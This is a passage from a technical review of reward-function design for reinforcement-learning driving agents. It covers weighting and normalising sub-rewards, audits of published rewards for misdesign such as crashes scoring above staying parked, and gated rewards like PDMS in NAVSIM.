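The last two terms have a different weakness because they depend on changes in overlap. The agent loses 2 points when it drives fully onto the sidewalk and gets them back when it leaves. Before discounting, the penalty for driving a hundred metres on the sidewalk is no larger than for driving one metre. The same applies to the opposite lane, which the agent entered about once every 180 metres in the town where it had trained, compared with about once every 10 kilometres for a conventional modular system. The reward may not be the main cause of this difference,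 since Dosovitskiy and colleagues also did little to tune the learning algorithm and trained the agent without the image variations they used for their imitation learner.

### Why the weights in the formula can mislead

The effective weight of a sub-reward, meaning its actual influence on the agent's choices, can differ greatly from its weight in the formula. Units are one reason, as in the kilometres example above. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money to avoid this problem.

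Changing the length of a time step can also change the trade-off, even if the weights stay the same. The default reward in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, is a weighted sum of the metres gained in each step and the car's speed as a share of its maximum. If a researcher halves the step length, the progress term still adds up to the length of the route, but the speed term adds up to twice as much because the agent receives it twice as often.

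Readers likewise need to know the time between decisions to interpret a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision ten seconds ahead counts for 78% of its nominal penalty if the agent decides every 400 milliseconds, but only 37% if it decides every 100 milliseconds. Readers often can't make these calculations, since only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied most closely gave the full reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

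Some terms apply once and others at every step. The reward in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) has a weight of 200 on collisions and 10 on following too closely. The penalty for following too closely applies at every step in which the centre of the car ahead is less than 8 metres away and the agent is not braking hard, so twenty such steps add up to the same penalty as hitting that car.

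Overlapping terms also give the same error more weight. In the same reward, the agent loses 1 point per step for each metre it is from the centre of the lane, and another point per step if it is more than 2 metres away. At 2.5 metres, it loses 3.5 points per step. According to the paper, the car can learn to wait for the episode to run out if the penalty for leaving the lane is too large.

Whether a collision penalty teaches the agent to stay parked depends on how well it already drives. Suppose the agent gains 1 point per metre of progress and loses 1,000 per collision. A beginner that crashes every 100 metres has a net loss of 900 points over that distance, so it scores higher by staying parked. A better driver that crashes every 10 kilometres has a net gain of 9,000 points between crashes. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value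 as the agent improves. This would let the agent learn to drive without leaving the final policy with too small a penalty for collisions.

A sub-reward influences the agent's choice of action only if its value differs between the available actions. If progress ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 across those actions and comfort from 0.98 to 1, comfort has a fifteenth of the influence of progress at equal weights. A designer who wants smoother driving may have to raise the comfort weight a great deal to see any change.

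### Putting sub-rewards on one scale

Normalisation means rescaling the sub-rewards so that their weights are easier to compare. The usual method is to divide each term by its range. highway-env, a set of simulated driving tasks, uses

reward = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

If the speed range is 20 to 30 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds a/10 to the reward. If the designer lowers the minimum to zero, it adds a/30. Offsetting a collision then takes three times as large a speed increase, although a and b have not changed. The trade-off between speed and collisions therefore depends on the range as well as on the weights.

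Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) normalised their reward terms and set most of the weights by ranking the objectives in levels. Each level's weight is 0.25 to the power of its rank, counting from zero. Progress and risk share the top rank with a weight of 1, driving style gets 0.25 and comfort gets 0.0625. The weights for style and comfort add up to about 0.31, so together they can't outweigh the full range of progress in a single step. They can still outweigh differences in progress smaller than 0.31, so the weights don't enforce a strict priority order.

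Two parts of the reward don't follow the rule for setting weights. Traffic rules rank above progress, but both have a weight of 1, so the penalty for breaking a traffic rule for one step is only as large as the reward for one step at maximum speed. An agent that could avoid ten steps of waiting by breaking a traffic rule for one step would usually get more reward by doing so. The weight of 50 on collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal came from trial and error, which is how most designers choose all their weights.

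Dividing by the maximum also makes the penalty for ordinary discomfort very small. Steady braking at 4 metres per second squared, half the maximum, gives a comfort penalty of 0.5 / 3 = 0.17, since acceleration is one of three terms in the average. After weighting, this is 0.01 per step, the same amount the agent would lose in the progress term by driving 0.06 metres per second slower. The agent will therefore give up far less progress for a smooth ride than the nominal 16 to 1 ratio between progress and comfort suggests.

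GRPO's division by the spread within a group is another form of normalisation. Designers can add the sub-rewards and then normalise the total, or normalise each sub-reward and then add, and the results can differ. Suppose a group has two trajectories, one with 0.9 for progress and 0.98 for comfort, the other with 0.6 and 1. With equal weights, the totals are 1.88 and 1.60, so normalising the total gives advantages of +1 and −1, and training favours the first trajectory. With separate normalisation, the first gets +1 for progress and −1 for comfort, and the second gets the reverse. Both advantages are then zero, because the 0.02 difference in comfort cancels the 0.3 difference in progress.

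Normalising each sub-reward separately keeps large ones from dominating small ones, but it also divides each weight w by σ, the standard deviation of that sub-reward within the group. The trade-off between sub-rewards therefore changes from scene to scene, even though the designer has fixed the weights. If one of sixteen trajectories crashes, its collision advantage before weighting is −3.9, but if eight crash, each gets −1. Penalising a crash more heavily when most trajectories avoided it may well be sensible.

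### What no choice of weights can express

A weighted sum can't require several conditions to hold together. Knox and colleagues give the example of success defined as reaching the destination without a collision. Suppose one sub-reward measures arrival and another the absence of collisions. Half of policy P's trips arrive without a collision, and the other half crash before arriving. Half of policy Q's trips arrive after a collision, and the other half never leave the car park. Both policies arrive on half their trips and avoid collisions on half, so every weighted sum of the two averages gives them the same score, even though P succeeds on half its trips and Q on none.

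Designers can solve this by adding a sub-reward for arriving without a collision, but the agent receives it only at the end of the trip. Jaeger and colleagues instead use a form of gate, in which infractions reduce or cut off the reward for progress.

Fixed weights also can't adapt to circumstances. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the best weights may differ between manoeuvres, so weights tuned for merging may be wrong for a crossing.

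A third limit concerns the shape of the Pareto front. Suppose we score three policies for a junction by adding each policy's average time to an expected collision penalty, which converts each collision into seconds of delay. The lowest score is best.

| Policy | Time | Collisions per 10,000 | Cost at 3,000 s per collision | Cost at 5,000 s | Cost at 7,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 5 s | 10 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
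| Moderate | 8 s | 5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Cautious | 9 s | 2 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

No policy dominates another, but the moderate one never has the lowest weighted sum of time and collisions. It beats the brisk policy only when the collision weight is above 6,000 seconds per collision, and the cautious one only when the weight is below 3,333. On a graph of time against collisions, the moderate policy lies on the worse side of the straight line between the other two, where the front is concave. As a designer raises the collision weight past 5,000, the best policy therefore switches directly from brisk to cautious. The three policies that Isele and colleagues measured going straight across don't have this problem, because the middle one lies on the better side of the line.

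A weighted sum arguably loses nothing of value here, because a random mix of the brisk and cautious policies beats the moderate one. A car that uses the brisk policy on a random quarter of its trips and the cautious policy on the rest averages 8 seconds and 4 collisions per 10,000. Such mixes can reach any point on the line between the two policies, so in expectation the front has no concave parts. But the weights don't determine the proportions of the mix. At 5,000 seconds per collision every mix scores the same, and at any other rate one of the two pure policies is best. The designer has to set the proportions another way, for example by limiting the collision rate.

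Mixing policies makes sense for a fleet operator who cares about the average over many trips. The car should choose its policy before it reaches the junction, since switching from brisk to cautious halfway across could leave it stopped in the path of traffic. Mixing doesn't help when every trip has to meet a standard. If no trip may exceed a collision risk of 6 in 10,000, the moderate policy complies, but the mixture breaks the limit on a quarter of trips. Mixing also makes the car harder for other drivers to predict, because they can't tell which policy it has picked.

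## Checking what trade-off a reward function encodes

Units, step lengths and the rules for ending an episode all change what a weight means, so it is hard to tell from a reward function's formula which trade-off it encodes. Comparing whole drives is more reliable. Without training an agent, a designer can describe two drives, add up the reward for each, and see whether the better drive gets the higher return.

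Knox and colleagues built a method around this idea in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. Their method has eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first five is flawed, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

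| Check | Question for the designer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping rewards | Does the agent earn points for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
| Preferences | Does the better of two drives get the higher return? | No in 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | How safe must driving be to score higher than staying parked? | In none of 9 as safe as a drunk teenager's |
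| Loopholes | Does bad behaviour raise the return? | One subtle case |
| Missing terms | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | Yes in all 10 |
| Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count given |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent drove well? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the publication leave out the discount factor, step length or similar details? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

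The second and third checks cover nine publications because collisions were impossible in the tenth.

### A crash against a parked car

For the preference test, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that everyone affected would choose the parked car. To calculate the returns, they assumed that the driving was otherwise faultless and that the route was 1 km long if they didn't know its length.

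The table below gives five of the nine results, including those for CIRL (2018), a CARLA agent that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and LeTS-Drive (2019), a planner for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
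| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,341.9 | −120 | −31.4 |

The first three rewards give the crash a higher score than the parked car, as do four more of the nine. One of those four is for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. In the first three, driving half the route earns far more points for progress or speed than a collision takes away. For the parked car to score higher under Chen and colleagues' reward, the collision penalty would have to be above 660 points instead of 10.

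These returns leave out discounting, which Knox and colleagues regard as an aid to learning and not part of the task. Applying Chen and colleagues' discount factor makes little difference here, as the crash still scores about 520 and the parked car about −29. Discounting may matter more in other cases, and a later lecture by Knox, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, lists it as a separate way for a reward to go wrong.

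The result also depends on the length of the route. If the agent earns a point per metre, a collision penalty of 600 passes the test on a 1 km route but fails on a 2 km route, where the car has earned 1,000 points by the time it crashes. A designer should therefore run the test on the longest route the agent will drive.

### The indifference point

The rewards of Isele and colleagues and of LeTS-Drive pass the preference test, but this shows only that a certain crash scores lower than staying parked. On a real trip a crash is merely possible, so the next check is to find out how likely it can be before driving scores lower than staying parked. Knox and colleagues solve

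G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

where G is the return and p, the indifference point, is the probability of arriving safely at which both choices score the same. The corresponding crash risk is 1 − p.

For example, suppose a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and staying parked score the same when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25. Driving scores higher if more than one trip in four ends safely. At p = 0.25, the car completes one trip for every three crashes. If the route is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway along it on average, the car covers a third of a kilometre on successful trips and half a kilometre on failed ones for each crash, or 0.83 km in total.

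For the reward of Isele and colleagues, the calculation runs as follows:

- A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps at −0.01 each, and earns a bonus of 1. The return is 0.8.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and costs 10 points. The return is −10.1.
- A car that stays put for the full 20 seconds loses 0.01 points on each of 100 steps. The return is −1.
- Therefore p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

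Under this reward, an agent that never sets off gets the same score as one that crashes on almost one crossing in six. The path is about 20 metres long, so the second agent collides once every 0.11 km.

Isele and colleagues' agents crashed far less often than that, at most 47 times in 10,000 trials of the manoeuvres described earlier. The indifference point is the highest crash rate at which driving would still score as well as leaving the car parked. It doesn't predict how often a trained agent will crash, because the agent still gains from avoiding any crash it can prevent by giving up only a little other reward.

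The LeTS-Drive calculation contains a misprint in the return for a crash. The agent loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, 0.1 for each acceleration and 1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. Both the preprint and the journal version give the return as −515.71, which leaves out the v² term. At the average speed of 1.35 metres per second, the agent loses 14.8 points for time, 0.9 for accelerating and 2,326.2 for the collision, so the return should be −2,341.9. The corrected return still gives the published result of p = 0.9617, or 1.02 km per collision.

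That is the strictest requirement among the nine rewards. For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crashes in the United States to estimate the crash rate of drunk 16 to 17-year-olds. They multiplied the rate for that age group by 37, which gives roughly 2,000 km per collision. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this, and the LeTS-Drive reward would still favour driving over parking if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as the drunk teenagers. To require the teenagers' level of safety from their agent, Isele and colleagues would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

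The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the human figures cover all kinds of roads and omit unreported crashes, while Isele and colleagues' agent only crosses junctions. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 20,000 times.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on the score given to not driving. Under the same reward, a parked car loses 1 point in a 20-second episode. At junctions with blocked views, the limit is 60 seconds, so a parked car loses 3 points, and driving then scores higher even if one crossing in three ends in a crash. LeTS-Drive has no bonus for arriving, so even a perfect trip scores −31. If leaving the car at home scored 0 instead of −120, driving would score lower no matter how safe it was. Changing this assumption therefore changes the qualitative results, although Knox and colleagues expected them to hold under other assumptions.

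### Would a stricter reward keep the car parked?

One objection to this test is that a heavy collision penalty can teach a poor driver to stay parked, as described earlier, and it then never improves. With a penalty of 180,000 in Isele and colleagues' task, driving scores higher than waiting only if the agent crashes less than once in 100,000 crossings. Their best agent for going straight across crashed once in 10,000 crossings, so it would have scored higher by waiting.

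Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest raising the penalty gradually during training, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They tested neither idea, but the objection is weaker now that many planners learn by imitation before reinforcement learning begins. If an agent never becomes safe enough even with this help, it should arguably stay parked.

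### Shaping rewards

Shaping rewards often speed up learning because the agent receives them long before it reaches a destination, but the agent may pursue them at the expense of the real goal. Among the 13 publications with shaping rewards, Knox and colleagues found penalties for changing lanes, for steering away from straight ahead, and for having the turn signal on. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

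Trading one real objective for another can be worthwhile, as when a car burns a little more fuel to avoid a likely collision. But a car shouldn't accept a higher collision risk to stay closer to the lane's centre, because lane position has no value in itself. Eight of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping rewards, and none of the eight explicitly separated these from the true reward, so readers can't tell which losses the designers intended.

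There is a safe way to add shaping rewards. The designer chooses a function Φ that rates each situation, such as minus the distance from the lane's centre, and rewards the agent for changes in it:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains points by moving towards the centre and loses them again by moving away, so over a whole drive the additions largely cancel. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that in tasks without an end this leaves the ranking of all behaviour unchanged, provided the drives being compared start from the same mix of situations. If episodes do end, Φ also has to be zero at the end, or the agent will be rewarded for where it stops.

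The sidewalk and opposite-lane terms in the 2017 CARLA reward have almost this form, so their penalties don't grow with distance. That would be good in a shaping reward added to a separate penalty for driving on the sidewalk, but the CARLA reward has no separate penalty.

Ordinary shaping rewards remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment among the commonly used rewards in CARLA, and *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* includes a penalty for distance from the lane's centre. Reward functions written by language models also contain them. In the 200 examined in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of racing-game agents, a reward for staying near the centre of the track was one of the ten most common components. The same kind of reward kept an earlier racing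 agent, reviewed by Knox and colleagues, from taking the best line through bends.

### Loopholes, missing terms and redundant terms

A loophole is behaviour that raises the return but that the designer would reject, such as waiting through a green light for the next red. Knox and colleagues suggest testing for a loophole by changing a drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and changed drives.

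One of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely appears to fail this test, because it favours driving slowly on an empty road. In *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), the agent loses points for departing from a desired speed that it sets itself. It earns points for keeping its distance from other cars, at about 7.5 per second on an empty road, and 100 points for arriving. On their assumptions, driving 1 km at 60 km/h takes 60 seconds and earns about 550 points, while driving it at 30 km/h takes 120 seconds and earns about 1,000. With discounting, the slow drive still scores higher, at about 555 points against 394. The agent may never have learned to exploit this.

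Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained driving agents. They suspect that designers had noticed and removed the worst ones during tuning.

Leaving an outcome out of the reward is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues list eight outcomes that a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. In their judgement, which they admit is subjective, all ten rewards omitted at least one. The most common terms were time, collisions and progress, and Isele and colleagues' reward contains only these three. Their agent therefore has no reason to avoid braking sharply if a gentler stop would take as long.

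Redundant terms give one outcome too much weight. If a reward function penalises both collisions and repair costs, it counts collision damage to the agent's own car twice. Removing either term would leave something out, because repair costs also reflect ordinary wear and the collision penalty also reflects harm to people. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to living things, harm to other objects and damage to the car itself, then dropping the last.

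### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until it drove acceptably.

Tuning a reward function by trial and error can produce one that works only in the setting where the designers tuned it. If they later train the agent for longer or on other roads, the same weights can have different effects. Trial and error also distorts comparisons between algorithms, since the reward suits the algorithm the designers used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, and when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of good driving.

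In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues measured how often such tuning goes wrong. They used a small grid world where an agent should keep its hunger satisfied for as long as possible but can eat only after drinking. Each reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. When they ranked thousands of these reward functions by how well the trained agents did, the rankings from different algorithms and settings were largely uncorrelated.

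Booth and colleagues then had 30 experts choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to their algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not perform the intended task. The paper explains that the experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the agent adds up rewards over time. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as having eaten, the agent can stay at the water and keep drinking. Driving tasks are usually harder and their rewards have more terms, so there is little reason to expect hand-tuning to work better for them.

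### Scoring rewards and automating the checks

The preference test can be turned into a score. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of drives, or of gambles between drives, and the score compares this ranking with the one implied by the reward. Without ties it is

score = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

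which runs from −1 to 1.

In one driving example, success scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than take the gamble, but otherwise agrees with the reward's ranking. The reward then matches the person's preferences on five of the six possible pairs of these four options, for an alignment score of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The score is fairly high even though the one mismatch means that the reward favours driving with a 10% crash risk over staying parked. Because the score counts every mismatch equally, a designer should also check which pairs the reward ranks wrongly. The return for a crash would have to be below −90 to correct this ranking.

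The score seems to help people choose weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them could see the returns for 15 pairs of landings that an expert had ranked, and six also saw the score. Agents trained with those six people's weights touched down on the landing pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain with so few people. Tuning was still laborious even with the score, taking an average of 44 adjustments.

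Some automated design systems include a similar test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. One of them, CARD, checks before training whether a new reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones. The paper's robotics tasks show that high scores can still come from loopholes in the reward. In walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped facing backwards earned a comparable reward.

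Testers also have to choose situations that reveal a reward's flaws. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes an automated search for road situations in which a proposed reward leads to bad driving. In one case, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a scene that may count as easy by simple measures of difficulty.

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues repeated many of Knox and colleagues' criticisms and called for a standard framework for validating rewards. No comparably broad audit seems to have covered the driving rewards published in 2025 and 2026, but the basic tests take only a few minutes when a paper gives the full formula.

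The reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), for example, gives 1 point for reaching the goal. A collision subtracts a base penalty plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. The base penalty is drawn at random between 0 and 3 during training. The time penalty applies only when the car moves or accelerates, so a parked car scores about 0. Suppose each trip has one goal, a crash ends the trip and there are no other penalties. A crash at 10 metres per second then scores between −1 and −4, so this reward passes the preference test that seven of the nine older reward functions failed. But its indifference point is between one and four safe trips per crash. On a 1 km route, the collision penalty would have to be about 2,000 to require driving as safe as the drunk teenager's.

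## Gates that let one sub-reward switch off or scale others

Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues tested scored a crash halfway along the route above staying parked, because enough progress can outweigh a collision in a weighted sum. Two remedies are a larger collision penalty and a gate that makes the progress reward depend on safety. With a gate, a car that crashes also loses some or all of the progress reward it had earned or could still have earned.

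### Ending the episode

The simplest gate ends the episode after a serious error. As in the roundabout, the agent then loses the rewards it could still have earned, so the deterrent weakens as the agent nears the end of the route. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per metre and can save time worth 1 point by taking a tight gap. Taking the gap is worthwhile only if the collision risk is below 1 in 500 when 500 metres remain, but this threshold rises to 1 in 10 when 10 metres remain. Designers therefore usually add a fixed penalty for collisions. If the remaining rewards are negative, as they were for the car waiting behind the fallen tree, ending the episode encourages the agent to crash.

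Jaeger and colleagues avoid this problem in CaRL by basing the reward almost entirely on route completion. Serious infractions end the episode, while lesser ones multiply the progress reward by a factor below 1. Suppose the factor for speeding is 0.8 and the car speeds for 100 metres. It loses a fifth of the reward for that distance, however fast it goes, and can't earn it back because each stretch of the route counts only once. Its only gain is that later rewards arrive sooner and are discounted less. But the factor has no effect when the car makes no progress, so a car that has stopped somewhere it shouldn't loses nothing at that moment.

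Jaeger and colleagues trained their agent with PPO and gave it the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. Larger updates had made agents collapse under the Roach reward but improved driving under their own. The final agent scored 64 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark of long routes. With small changes, the same method scored 91.3 in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving, when other traffic followed its recorded movements, and 90.6 when that traffic reacted to the agent. The comparison of update sizes is better evidence for the reward than the final scores, because the final agent also had far more experience than earlier agents.

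### Switching to another reward function

A designer can also write several reward functions and switch between them depending on the situation. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, the passenger chooses by asking for fast driving, comfort or a stop. In fast mode, the agent earns up to 3 points per one-second step for driving at the speed limit. Comfort mode halves this to 1.5 points and subtracts the square of the jerk. An agent that changes its acceleration by 2 metres per second squared within one step loses 4 points, more than it earns from two steps at the speed limit. Both modes have the same penalties for collisions, red lights and failing to yield at pedestrian crossings.

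The stop mode drops all of these terms. The agent earns points for standing still, gets a large penalty for keeping or raising its speed, and gets nothing for braking. This suits an emergency, but the formula doesn't discourage stopping in the middle of a junction or braking hard in front of another car.

Some traffic rules depend on what the car did earlier, so the current situation isn't enough to choose the reward. For example, a car rolling slowly over the line at a stop sign may have stopped a moment ago or not at all. A reward machine divides the task into stages, each with its own reward function, and defines the events that move the agent from one stage to the next. At the stop sign, the first stage could penalise crossing the line. Once the car has stopped near the line, the second stage would begin and reward progress again. The agent needs the current stage in its input, because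 otherwise the same action could earn different rewards in situations that look identical to the agent.

### PDMS and EPDMS as rewards

The most common gate in recent work comes from NAVSIM. Designers often use the benchmark's score directly as the reward, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OWMDrive*, for example, use the standard PDMS formula:

reward = no collision × on drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

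Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and TTC is a score for keeping the time-to-collision above a safe limit. The whole reward is zero if the car leaves the drivable area or causes a collision, except that a collision with a static object only halves it (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *WAM-Flow*).

EPDMS, the extended version, adds two more factors outside the brackets, for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. Inside the brackets, it adds lane keeping and splits comfort into two terms, one of which measures whether successive plans agree. Progress accounts for 5/16 of the weight inside the brackets, down from 5/12 in PDMS.

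### How much collision risk PDMS allows

If the planner knew the outcome of every plan, PDMS would put safe plans ahead of any plan that causes a collision with another road user. But a planner that works from camera images can't be certain, and it learns to maximise the average score over scenes that look alike to it. Suppose it can choose between a fast plan with progress of 0.9 and a slow one with progress of 0.6, both with perfect TTC and comfort:

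- The fast plan scores (4.5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.958 if it doesn't crash.
- The slow plan is certain to be safe and scores (3 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.833.
- If the fast plan has a probability p of scoring zero, its expected score is 0.958 × (1 − p).
- The two plans are equal when 1 − p = 0.833 / 0.958, which gives p = 0.13.

The fast plan therefore has the higher expected score up to a collision risk of about 13%. Under a strict priority order, any extra risk would rule it out. If the possible collision is with a static object, the limit doubles to 26%, because such a collision only halves the score.

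These risks apply to a plan lasting four seconds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that ran a 13% risk every four seconds would crash about once every 300 metres. Like the indifference point, the 13% is a break-even risk, not a forecast. The same trade-off applies to small gains, so increasing progress from 0.87 to 0.90 is worth a collision risk of about 1.3%.

A car that stands still scores zero for progress but gets full marks for time-to-collision and comfort, so its total is 7/12, or 0.583. A plan with full progress therefore has a higher expected score than standing still unless its collision risk exceeds 42%.

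### How the terms inside the brackets affect safety

Adding rewards for progress and comfort can make a planner less safe, even when safety scores multiply the rest of the reward. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the planner ZTRS in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*. ZTRS chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 four-second trajectories and learns from EPDMS without imitating the human driver in each scene. They trained it first on the safety terms alone, which here included TTC and lane keeping, then added progress and finally comfort.

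| Terms in the reward | No collision | Progress | Agreement between plans | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The rise in EPDMS is unsurprising, since EPDMS includes the terms that Li and colleagues added to the reward. The fall in the collision score, from 98.6 to 97.8, is more informative. It means that the points lost to collisions rose by more than half, from 1.4 to 2.2. A strict priority for avoiding collisions would have prevented this, although some of the 0.8-point difference could be chance, since each score comes from a single training run.

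The weights inside the brackets also determine how much risk is worth taking. Xu and colleagues trained their planner once with the standard weights and once with the TTC weight raised from 5 to 20. The higher weight makes progress a smaller share of the score, so the break-even risk in the example above falls from 13% to 6%. The trained planner became more cautious, with its collision score rising from 99.2 to 99.5 and its TTC score from 97.0 to 97.9, while progress fell from 82.3 to 80.1.

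Xu and colleagues conclude that the standard weights are best because they gave the highest PDMS, 90.3 against 89.7. But PDMS is calculated with those same weights, so the comparison favours them and can't show whether two points of progress are worth the extra collisions.

### Rewarding progress only after a safety test

Another kind of gate gives a trajectory its progress reward only if it passes a safety test. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, use

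reward = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × progress

where F is 1 if the trajectory avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area and passes the TTC test, and 0 otherwise. S is a graded safety score from 0 to 1, based on how much room the car leaves and how late any violation occurs. An unsafe trajectory gets only S, so it scores at most 1. A safe trajectory scores between 2 and 2.75.

Unlike PDMS, this gate includes TTC in its safety test. Under PDMS, a plan that fails the TTC test can still score 0.583. Progress also matters much less here than under PDMS, since it can add only 0.25 to a reward of at least 2. Suppose S is 0.8 for a safe plan and 0.4 for an unsafe one. Increasing progress from 0.6 to 0.9 then offsets about a 3% risk of failing the gate, compared with 13% under PDMS.

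Sun and colleagues trained the same planner with each reward:

| Training | No collision | On drivable area | TTC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| PDMS as reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Training the planner with PDMS as the reward improved its progress but made it somewhat less safe, as measured by collisions and time-to-collision (TTC). The layered reward gave the same progress without those safety losses, so the planner trained on PDMS was not on the Pareto front.

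The layered reward ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, but by itself it did not keep the planner from giving up safety for progress. Sun and colleagues had trained this planner on corrected versions of its own failures before reinforcement learning. When they skipped that stage and applied the layered reward directly to the imitation-trained planner, progress rose from 81.1 to 88.8, but the collision score fell from 98.6 to 97.8 and TTC from 95.4 to 94.1.

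Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, keep PDMS and add a bonus to it:

reward = PDMS + λ × progress × (2 − progress)

The bonus applies only if the trajectory has perfect scores for collisions, drivable area, time to collision and comfort. The bonus is curved, so the first metres of progress earn more than the last. Four versions of a planner, trained from the same checkpoint, differed only in λ. PDMS was 88.738 without the bonus, 88.749 with λ at 0.5, 88.840 at 1 and 88.720 at 2.

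The best gain, 0.101 points, is probably too small to distinguish from chance. Ma and colleagues give no uncertainty range for it, but their 95% interval for another comparison, a difference of −0.084 points, runs from −0.284 to 0.128.

The bonus also doesn't discourage risking a collision. With λ at 1, the fast plan's break-even collision risk rises slightly, from 13% to 14%, because the bonus for the extra progress offsets the larger loss in a crash. The bonus does discourage TTC violations. It lowers the fast plan's break-even risk of failing the TTC test from 30% under PDMS alone to 20%.

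The table compares the break-even collision risks, assuming all other scores are perfect. For the layered reward, it uses the values of S given above.

| Reward | Progress of 0.9 instead of 0.6 | Full progress instead of standing still |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 13% | 42% |
| EPDMS | 10% | 31% |
| PDMS with four times the TTC weight | 6% | 19% |
| PDMS with the bonus of Ma and colleagues (λ = 1) | 14% | 71% |
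| Layered reward of Sun and colleagues | 3% | 11% |

A safety test can also control a bonus for something other than progress. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) rewards novel trajectories. Its planner predicts the camera images that would follow from each trajectory, and greater uncertainty in those predictions means the trajectory is less like the training data. The method adds the novelty bonus to PDMS only if PDMS exceeds a threshold.

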